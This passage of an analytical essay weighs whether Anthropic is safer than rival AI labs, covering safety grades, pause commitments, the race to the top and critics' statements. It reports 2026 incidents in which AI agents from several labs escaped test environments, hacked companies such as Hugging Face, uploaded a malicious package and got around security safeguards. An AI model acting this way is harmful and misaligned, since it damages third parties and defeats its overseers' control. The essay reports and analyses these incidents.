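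A company can also be safer in one respect than in another. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic has focused on possible future catastrophes and given too little attention to present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The graders gave Anthropic the top mark for current harms, a B−, but criticised its military work.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

Soon after the institute stopped collecting evidence, several labs had the same kind of accident. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

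Anthropic described four incidents of its own in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the real internet. In one case, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly even given what they had been told, because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything. British government testers separately reported another incident.

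Meta and Google then confirmed incidents too. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and the Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

Ranking the labs by counting these cases would be a mistake, because outsiders don't know how many tests each lab ran or how hard it looked for problems afterwards. Suppose one lab runs 1,000 such tests, has four break-ins and discloses all of them, while another runs 200, has two and discloses one. The public sees four break-ins at the first lab and one at the second, although the second lab's tests go wrong more than twice as often (1% against 0.4%).

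The incidents are still evidence against Anthropic having a large safety advantage. Anthropic connected a hacking test to the real internet, a basic error that a more careful developer is supposed to avoid. Four companies with overall grades from C+ to D+ had similar accidents within a few months, which suggests that better published policies don't reliably prevent them. In Anthropic's favour, it published an unflattering judgement of its own models, which other developers can learn from.

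### Which practices rivals copied

Even if Anthropic is not much safer than its rivals, it could reduce the overall risk by making them safer. Under Amodei's "race to the top" theory, rivals will adopt safety practices after Anthropic has shown that they work. The best example is a policy that links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. In February 2025, Meta published a framework and xAI published a draft of one.

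The order fits Amodei's account, but the dates also match government deadlines. In autumn 2023 the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park. Google DeepMind's framework came out days before the next summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks by the following summit, in Paris. Meta and xAI published theirs within days of the Paris summit, so a promise to governments explains their timing better than Anthropic's example does.

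OpenAI's quick response is better evidence of influence, but METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea, and OpenAI could have heard it from METR directly.

For other practices, Anthropic was sometimes the one following:

| Practice | Earlier | Later | What else could explain the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards tied to capabilities | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023; Google DeepMind, 2024; Meta and xAI, 2025 | Government summits |
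| Published rules for a model's behaviour | DeepMind, 2022 | Anthropic, 2023; OpenAI, 2024 | Users asking why models refuse requests |
| Published standing instructions for a chatbot | Anthropic, 2024 | xAI, 2025 | A scandal over xAI's chatbot |
| Research on models' inner workings | Google and OpenAI, before 2021 | Anthropic, from 2021 | Researchers changing employers |

When Anthropic wrote its first set of rules for Claude in 2023, it borrowed some from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's research on models' inner workings, had done similar work at Google and OpenAI before he co-founded the company. Amodei often cites this research as something rivals copied. Anthropic's results may well have led those rivals to expand it, but the idea started at their companies.

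Pressure from employees is a plausible cause of many such changes. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a list saved by a web user in July 2026, shows who signed a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies. Anthropic employed 533 of the 1,134 signatories, and OpenAI, Google and Meta together employed 583. A company with hundreds of worried employees might adopt a safety practice because they ask for it, whatever Anthropic does. But if those employees point to Anthropic when they ask, their pressure may be how the race to the top works.

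Laws also affect what companies publish. Staff at the Future of Life Institute noted that five companies, including Anthropic, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The institute also hopes to change companies' behaviour by creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards, according to its summary of the index (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

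### How much influence is worth

The best case for influence is that Anthropic's example worked through governments as well as companies. When Anthropic published its policy in 2023, no law required one. Within 17 months four competitors had similar policies, and California now requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. On this view, the summits and laws are partly a result of Anthropic's influence, so they don't compete with it as explanations. The index scores also fit this view. Between summer 2025 and summer 2026, OpenAI gained 0.18 points, Google DeepMind 0.25 and Meta 0.26, while Anthropic's score hardly changed.

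Those gains are small, though, and the institute changed some of its indicators between editions. xAI, the company that most needed to improve, lost 0.58 points over the same year, so whatever raised the other companies' scores didn't raise xAI's.

The best argument against influence is that the practices that spread were easy to adopt. A framework takes a few weeks of staff time, and the institute found that the published ones sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear answer to who can stop a release. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety. Where a commitment might have required a real sacrifice, as with promises to pause, the leading companies have retreated together. This is roughly what one would expect from the recruiting example in Amodei's November essay, in which rivals have a reason to copy easy practices but not demanding ones.

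Influence can be added to the break-even rule. Suppose that the lab's presence lowers the risk from its rivals by *i* points. With *p* as the lab's chance of winning, *R* as the rival's risk, *C* as its own and *a* as the risk added by acceleration, entry helps only if:

*a* < *p*(*R* − *C*) + (1 − *p*)*i*

In the earlier example, with *p* = 0.4, *R* = 30 and *C* = 15, the limit on *a* was 6 points. If the lab also makes its rivals 5 points safer, the limit rises to 9. This influence matters most for a lab that is unlikely to win. With *p* = 0.1, it raises the limit from 1.5 points to 6, which supports Amodei's claim that a lab can do good without leading.

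But *i* can also be negative. If rivals respond to a new competitor by cutting corners, and this makes them 10 points more dangerous, the limit at *p* = 0.4 falls from 6 to zero. The evidence on published frameworks suggests that Anthropic has somewhat improved its rivals' written policies. Nobody has shown how much that lowers the risk from their models, or whether it outweighs the risk added by the pressure to keep up.

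### The MisAnthropic statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

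The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Leaders of groups that want to pause AI development also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Constantin (2026) remarked in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that these people rarely agree on anything about AI.

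A coalition this broad shows that distrust of Anthropic extends beyond one faction. But the signatories can't all have the same objection, because someone who wants AI built faster and someone who wants it stopped would ask Anthropic to do opposite things. A Fields Medal also doesn't qualify someone to judge a lab's safety practices, though several other signatories, such as the machine learning researchers Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, work on AI safety.

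More importantly, the signatories don't claim that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. Their preamble describes all of the companies as racing, and singles out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company. The good-actor rationale only requires Anthropic to be safer than the developers who would replace it, so that premise could be true even if the signatories are right that Anthropic isn't safe. Some of Anthropic's own staff talk in similar terms. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September over safety, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with some of what Coxon said. Fortune (2026) quoted Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

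Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. This is a second-hand report about people he didn't name, but they could be right even if Anthropic is the most careful lab. Suppose Anthropic has a 60% chance of building the decisive system first and a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, while two rivals each have a 20% chance of being first and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if they are. Anthropic then contributes 9 percentage points of risk and each rival contributes 6, for a total of 21%. But if Anthropic disappeared and companies as careless as those rivals took its place, the total would rise to 30%, leaving aside any effect Anthropic has on how fast AI is developed.

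The charge about regulation is hard to settle from outside. In October a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and circulated in Congress leaked to the press. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a defence by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the draft put ideas Anthropic had promoted for months into legislative language, and that it left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it, so a weak draft is a bad sign whatever the company would ideally want.

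Rules that match what Anthropic already does would burden it less than its rivals, so it could support them out of self-interest. But a company that sincerely believed in its practices would also want them made compulsory. Support for a rule that would slow Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence of sincerity.

The closest thing to a public reply came ten days after the statement, when an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought to create a race to the top and remained true to its vision. The spokesperson restated the strategy but did not answer the charges. In September, after Coxon resigned, a spokesperson had told City AM that Anthropic has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The index mostly supports this comparison with rivals, but Coxon's complaint was about the danger itself.

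### Judging one's own case

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the signatories' common worry as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Karpf had made a related objection in September that doesn't depend on Anthropic being deluded. He accepted that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but still thought it wrong for the AI industry to shape its own regulation, because money predictably distorts good intentions. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts consulted by the Associated Press similarly thought Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

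Karpf's argument would hold even if Anthropic's opinion of itself were correct. We don't let judges hear cases involving companies whose shares they own, even if they would rule fairly, because outsiders can't tell which judges would.

Anthropic can reply that somebody had to decide before any regulator existed. Its founders couldn't avoid judging themselves, because staying out would also have meant deciding how they compared with OpenAI and Google. That reply is fair for 2021 but weaker now, when the company could agree to let an outside body overrule it.

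Amodei offered part of this in his September essay, where he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answered that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, since they would depend on Anthropic's backers if the backers paid them, and would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if nobody matched its salaries. He thought the arrangement would resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron more than banking supervision.

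METR's assessment that autumn partly supports both of them. METR published an estimate that was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, and a captured evaluator might have softened it. But Anthropic controlled which evidence METR could publish and dropped part of the study midway.

Karpf's worry about salaries would apply to government inspectors too, since no public agency will match what frontier labs pay. Bank examiners also earn less than many of the bankers they supervise. Examiners can still do their job because a bank can't send them home and regulators can fine it or shut it down, but METR has neither protection at Anthropic.

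## Will the good actor slow down when it matters?

METR can't make Anthropic stop. The last premise of the good-actor rationale is that the developer will slow down or stop when safety requires it, and for now that depends on the company choosing to do so. Without this premise, a lab could use the rationale to justify building any system, however dangerous.

Suppose a lab thinks its next system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30% chance. According to the rationale, it should carry on. If the risks then rise to 45% and 60%, the gap is still 15 points, so by the same reasoning the lab should still carry on. A lab that only compares itself with more careless rivals will never find its own system too dangerous to build.

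The "better us than someone worse" argument also counts against a pause of any length, at any time. A six-month pause might let a careless rival take the lead, and a six-week pause would bring that rival six weeks closer. Each new model may be only a little riskier than the last, so there is never an obvious moment to give up the lead. A lab can therefore sincerely intend to stop when it has to and still decide against stopping every time.

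The calculation changes if stopping affects what rivals do. Let *C* be the risk from the lab's own system, *R* the risk from the rival's, and *S* the risk if everybody slows down. Assume that the lab would win if it carried on. If it stops, the rival either follows, with probability *q*, or goes on to win. The average risk after stopping is *qS* + (1 − *q*)*R*, which is lower than *C* when:

*q* > (*R* − *C*)/(*R* − *S*)

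If a general slowdown would reduce the risk to 5%, the lab in the first example should stop if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to follow. In the second example, the threshold is 27%. The rationale can therefore justify stopping, and the threshold falls as the danger grows, even if the lab's safety advantage stays the same. But if a lab assumes its rivals would never follow, the rationale will always justify continuing.

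### The pause commitment and what replaced it

Anthropic's original commitment to pause depended on its own safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models reached a level before the required safeguards were in place. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon and Anthropic hadn't yet secured it against theft, the company would have to wait even if OpenAI didn't.

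From the start, the policy said Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A later version extended this exception to ordinary competitors. If another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would then add little to the overall risk.

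Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the strictest safeguards into the second category. Anthropic instead promised a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. It also kept a narrower commitment to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

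Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This is the good-actor rationale applied to whether the company itself should slow down. Anthropic also had practical reasons. Tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and a company probably couldn't reach the highest levels of security without a government's help.

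The practical reasons are fairly good. A company that can't keep a promise does better to say so than to break it quietly. The main reason is weaker, because Anthropic already had less careful competitors in 2023, and the commitment was only worth making if it would hold even when those competitors carried on.

Outsiders also lost a way to check on the company. Under the old policy, they could ask whether its safeguards had fallen behind its models. The new promise depends on how Anthropic's leaders judge the company's lead and the danger. It doesn't apply if they think the company is a month behind, and they can decide that even a month's lead is too small to count. By autumn 2026 Anthropic was describing itself as the leader, so the first condition appeared to be met and the promise depended only on its leaders' view of the danger.

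### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had put similar conditions in their own policies a year earlier. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 noted that some protections benefit society much less unless everyone adopts them, and said that the company's own adoption might depend on what others did.

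This makes sense for some dangers. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, a lab gains little by making its own model refuse. It makes less sense when the danger is that a lab loses control of its own system, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make that system safer.

If every lab has such a clause, a single careless developer can lower standards across the industry. Suppose three labs rate 9, 8 and 3 on some scale of precautions. The first could drop to 4 and still be ahead of the third, and the second could then point to two competitors with weaker precautions. This is the reverse of Amodei's race to the top. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment would at least let the public see standards fall.

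### What slowed down in autumn 2026

In September 2026, seven months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, for two reasons. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also persuaded him that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

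Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about future dangers. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He has therefore given a reason to slow down that didn't apply in 2023. But he also said that pacing frontier development doesn't mean halting training.

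The first of his plan's three steps was to embed outside evaluators in each company, and it was the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for anyone else. The second needs companies in democratic countries to coordinate, in some cases with legal support from their governments, and the third needs agreement with authoritarian states. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. He also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, which makes it harder for any lab to use the lack of either as an excuse.

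Anthropic went further on 30 November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it.

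Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described a third measure, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Lotz also reported that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

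| Measure | Did it depend on other companies? | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | Little time, but some privacy |
| OpenAI's training delay | No, but it followed a security failure | Some time on its most powerful models |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No | At least six weeks on its next model |
| Anthropic's staff transfers | No | The work of over 100 people on capabilities |
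| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Two weeks' use of each new frontier model in capabilities research |
| OpenAI's publication of its models' losses | No | Competitors can see how far it has got |
| Limits across the industry or between countries | Yes | Nothing until others agree |

Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He announced the delay in the same essay that called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". By delaying, Anthropic showed that it doesn't think every unilateral slowdown hands the lead to someone worse, or at least that it thinks a short one is worth the risk.

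The pause may have delayed Anthropic less than it appeared to. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post sharing the announcement, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use its computers for the next stage of training in the meantime. If so, some of the delay would have happened anyway. Another commenter thought a sham pause would provoke a whistleblower. Embedded evaluators could answer the first commenter's question by checking what the computers were doing.

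ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't consider it a serious loss. The sacrifice may have been small, or labs may be able to take more caution than they think without serious financial harm.

The 14-day wait probably delays a company's research only slightly at present. If a new model makes capabilities research 20% faster than the previous model did, the company loses about three days of work by waiting two weeks to use it. If the new model doubles the speed, the company loses two weeks of work at the old speed. The company therefore loses more work by waiting as recursive self-improvement speeds up, which is when slowing down would be most useful.

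### OpenAI's losses and a common limit

OpenAI's most unusual contribution was publishing data that labs normally keep secret. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, so a lower loss means a better model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI released the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

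Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agreed that the company had made a real sacrifice.

Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his prediction that further transformative capabilities would appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's models would have taken about eleven months to cross that range at the earlier pace, but would take less than seven weeks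 at the recent pace, about as long as Anthropic's delay.

Such a limit would resemble Anthropic's original pause commitment. A lab would have to stop because of how capable its model was and how little anyone understood it, regardless of how advanced its rivals' models were. If its rivals had adopted the same limit, stopping wouldn't give them the lead.

Comparing losses between labs is difficult, though. Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens (the chunks a model processes) per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 700. The one that splits the file into 1,000 tokens has a loss per token of 0.70, while the one that splits it into 1,250 has a loss per token of 0.56 and seems to have gone far past the limit, although it predicts the file no better.

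In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and write code. A lab could therefore stay at the limit and still make its models more capable by doing more reinforcement learning.

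Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve "in kind", twelve days after OpenAI's. This is a small example of the race to the top, with OpenAI leading and Anthropic following. It is also some evidence that *q*, the chance that a rival responds to a unilateral step, isn't zero, at least when the step is easy to copy.

### The dispute over stopping alone

In October 2026 Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, published *Against SURA*. He used SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", to mean the view that a company worried about alignment must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it, and that its worried employees should quit even if they work on safety. Countries would have the same duty to stop.

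According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and that much of the remaining hope depends on safety-minded companies being ahead when AI becomes dangerous. He calls this fallback Plan C. He argues that calls for companies to stop will mostly persuade those that already worry about safety, which could leave the race to companies that don't.

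Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supported Alexander with an economic argument. Decker argues that careful monitoring and delays cost money, so companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up, and companies would then take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says this didn't affect his views. Decker also thinks AI has no realistic way to kill everyone within the next three years. If he is right, stopping today is less urgent, but that doesn't help decide whether a lab should stop later.

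Mowshowitz accepted that a global pause may fail and that people should prepare for that. But he thought reasonable versions of SURA would probably help both the pause and the fallback, and that public resignations obviously work. The events of September fit his view of resignations. ABC News reported that the industry's leaders called for a slowdown after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning. Amodei gave other reasons for his call, though, so the resignation may not have caused it.

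Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to plans like Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He compared this approach with an openly nationalist call for America to win the race. He found the two very different in tone but nearly the same in practice, because in both, people who consider themselves good accelerate so that bad people don't get there first. He also used Alexander's own earlier argument against him. Alexander had written that logical debate is an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks Plan C is the opposite of that ideal, because a reckless lab that sincerely believed itself careful could follow it just as easily as a careful one.

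Alexander replied that he had repeatedly ranked a pause by everyone first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. Pace (2026) quotes him in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* as writing that a failed attempt to strike a bargain doesn't mean the better side should surrender. For example, he wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting merely because war is evil.

Pace offered different comparisons, including one in which drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government and a second group arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. A government that had just stopped the cartels would be very unlikely to reward the second group.

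Alexander's analogies are about someone who can stop only their own side, as a single lab can, while Pace's are about a government that can stop both sides and plainly should. In Pace's last example, which is closer to a lab employee's position, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one, reasoning that its own people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Its staff can't stop the competitor, but they can leave and condemn both companies. Alexander would answer that if they all left, the competitor's device would be the only one.

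### Pausing on condition that others follow

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argued that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving, an AI safety researcher, proposed that a frontier lab announce that it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps also its smaller capabilities experiments. The lab would move the affected staff to alignment and existing products, and would resume training if others didn't pause in response. It would define the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on one definition with every competitor.

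A failed pause of this kind costs the lab some time, whereas after a permanent stop the lab has given up the race. Take the earlier example, where the lab's own risk *C* is 15% and a general slowdown would reduce it to *S*, 5%. Suppose a failed pause adds *k* = 2 points of risk, because it makes the lab less likely to win. The average risk after pausing is then *qS* + (1 − *q*)(*C* + *k*), which is lower than *C* when:

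*q* > *k*/(*C* − *S* + *k*)

With these numbers, a pause is worth trying if the lab thinks its rival is at least about 17% likely to follow, rather than at least 60%. Even someone who doubts that a pause would work might therefore want to try one.

The weakness is that if everyone knows the lab will resume after three months, a rival can keep working and gain three months. A longer pause puts more pressure on rivals but raises *k*. Anthropic's six-week delay was even less likely to make others follow, because its length didn't depend on what they did.

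Irving also disagreed with Alexander about whether it is easier to persuade a company to promise a pause if others pause too than to persuade it to go first. Irving pointed out that such a promise requires the company to act later on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies don't tend to do. For example, if OpenAI delayed one training run but expanded another, its rivals would have to decide whether that counted as a pause. Evaluators inside several labs and comparable figures on loss would make that easier to judge.

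### Spending a lead on safety

Plan C also includes a late pause. In Buterin's summary, the safety-minded companies widen their lead for as long as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and concentrate on making one system safe, then release it just before the others catch up. CA23 thinks Anthropic has a similar plan and expects the company to have less than a month of lead to use.

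Whether a month is enough depends on how much researchers can do in it. If AI made safety research twelve times faster, as Anthropic's staff informally report, they could do in a month what used to take a year. But some experiments take weeks however many researchers there are. The lab would also be relying on AI systems to check AI systems when it trusted them least.

A lead measured in the lab's own progress can also last longer than it sounds. If the lab advances twice as fast as its nearest rival, the rival needs two months to cover what the lab did in its last month. But a rival that steals the model can catch up immediately, so the security work that Anthropic gave as a reason for its delay would be essential to any such plan.

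Some people argue that a company wastes its lead by pausing early, because the most dangerous models will appear later and will also teach researchers the most. This is a reasonable argument for waiting, but it could also be used to justify never pausing. A lab would have to recognise the critical moment while its commercial success was greatest and its rivals were close behind. The longer it waits, the less time it has to correct a mistake about the timing.

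### A duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has argued that people who build dangerous AI because of the circumstances also take on a duty to change those circumstances. One can accept this without deciding whether a lab should stop. A surgeon in a field hospital may be right to operate with dirty instruments if the patient would otherwise die. But if she does so for a year without asking for a steriliser, her colleagues will start to doubt that she had no choice.

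By this standard, Anthropic has done more than most. Its chief executive has publicly asked for binding rules, speed limits on self-improving AI, and talks with China. Its leaked federal bill is less convincing evidence because safety advocates considered it too weak.

Carlsmith (2026), writing from inside the company but only for himself, reached a position close to Soares's in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argued that the world should at least build the ability to stop if stronger evidence of danger appears. If survival turned out to require a long slowdown, he wrote, people who oppose any restraint would in effect be planning to die. But he saw a serious obstacle in enforcement. Governments can track large numbers of chips, but it is much harder to stop people from finding better methods, which make any chips that escape control more powerful. He also worried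 that restraint could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian states.

The lab itself is also part of the circumstances. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that by racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, Anthropic induces its competitors to do both. OpenAI and Anthropic can each point to the other's speed as a reason for their own. On Soares's view, each company would then have a duty to weaken the other's excuse. Anthropic could, for example, promise to match any slowdown that evaluators confirm at OpenAI and Google. The promise would require nothing of Anthropic unless they slowed down, and it would give them less reason to fear that stopping would leave Anthropic in front.

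## Does a good self-image explain what the labs do?

When a lab that brands itself as safety-focused drops a promise to pause, or buys enough chips to stay in front, outsiders can explain the choice in at least four ways. It could be moral licensing, if its leaders feel that a good record entitles them to some risk or makes the risk look innocent. It could be motivated reasoning, if they want to stay in front and favor the evidence that supports doing so. It could be a sincere strategy, if they weighed the evidence fairly and concluded that the world is safer with them in front. Or it could be commercial pressure, if competitors, customers and investors leave them little choice whatever they think.

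These explanations predict different things, but they can all be partly right. Money helps make a conclusion attractive, so commercial pressure often works through motivated reasoning, and a lab with a sincere strategy still has to pay for its chips.

| Explanation | Its distinctive prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | Soon after a costly safety measure, the lab accepts risks it would have refused before | Costly measures lead to more caution |
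| Motivated reasoning | The lab doubts good news about its rivals and readily believes bad news | The lab credits a rival's improvement even when this weakens its own case |
| Sincere strategy | The lab eases off as its rivals become safer | The lab keeps up its pace however much they improve |
| Commercial pressure | Labs without the safety brand behave the same way | The lab gives up income that its competitors take |

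A biased view of rivals can change what a lab decides under the break-even rule for entering the race. A lab with a 40% chance of winning and a 15% risk of catastrophe, facing a rival with a 30% risk, could justify adding up to 6 points of risk through acceleration. If the rival reforms and its risk falls to 18%, the limit drops to 0.4 × (18 − 15) = 1.2 points. A lab that credits only a third of the improvement will think the rival's risk is still 26% and put the limit at 4.4 points. If its pace adds 3 points, it will carry on when it should slow down, while believing it is following the rule.

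Real cases are harder to interpret. A sincere lab needn't slow down when one rival improves if it also fears another, as Amodei fears authoritarian states. But a lab that just wanted to keep going would also find a new rival to fear. Similar conduct at other labs is ambiguous too, because a lab whose strategy requires keeping up with the leaders has to do much of what they do. We can also learn little about licensing by comparing labs, since a lab could be more careful than all its rivals and still be less careful than it would be if its staff thought less well of themselves.

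The licensing experiments used mostly students and online workers, and the research on firms studied ordinary companies. None of this work measured licensing among AI developers. The evidence about the labs is mainly their actions and what current and former employees say about those actions.

### Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, did research on training models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He left partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better off, and published his letter about three months later, on 26 November 2026.

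He grants that Anthropic was founded on a sincere premise, that the world would be better off if the people developing AGI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He also thinks the company selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But if you believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead becomes an altruistic act, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay at the frontier. He was disturbed by how much it seemed to take before the company would make a decision that risked falling behind.

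Zarkesh thinks this helps explain how Anthropic went from doubting whether to do capabilities research at all to wanting to push towards recursive self-improvement. He says competition also led Anthropic to abandon safety policies. His examples are that it dropped its pause commitment and reversed a decision to stop offering zero data retention, under which it doesn't store what business customers send.

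He also worries that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors' intentions, especially Altman's. Much of the company's justification for pushing the frontier is that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, so the more charitable its view of them, the harder its own acceleration is to defend. Individuals have the same incentive. People who think of themselves as altruists find it "extraordinarily uncomfortable" to consider that their work might be harmful, and he found it harder to dismiss that possibility as competitors came to share Anthropic's concerns.

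Zarkesh credits Anthropic with useful safety research, better industry norms and real unilateral sacrifices. But he believes it has also sped up the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese developers models to distil, and pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He also thinks its hostile view of competitors and China has hampered cooperation. He still thinks Anthropic could do a great deal of good, and doesn't conclude that it should close. In his view, the case for its existence no longer needs to rest on pessimism about everyone else.

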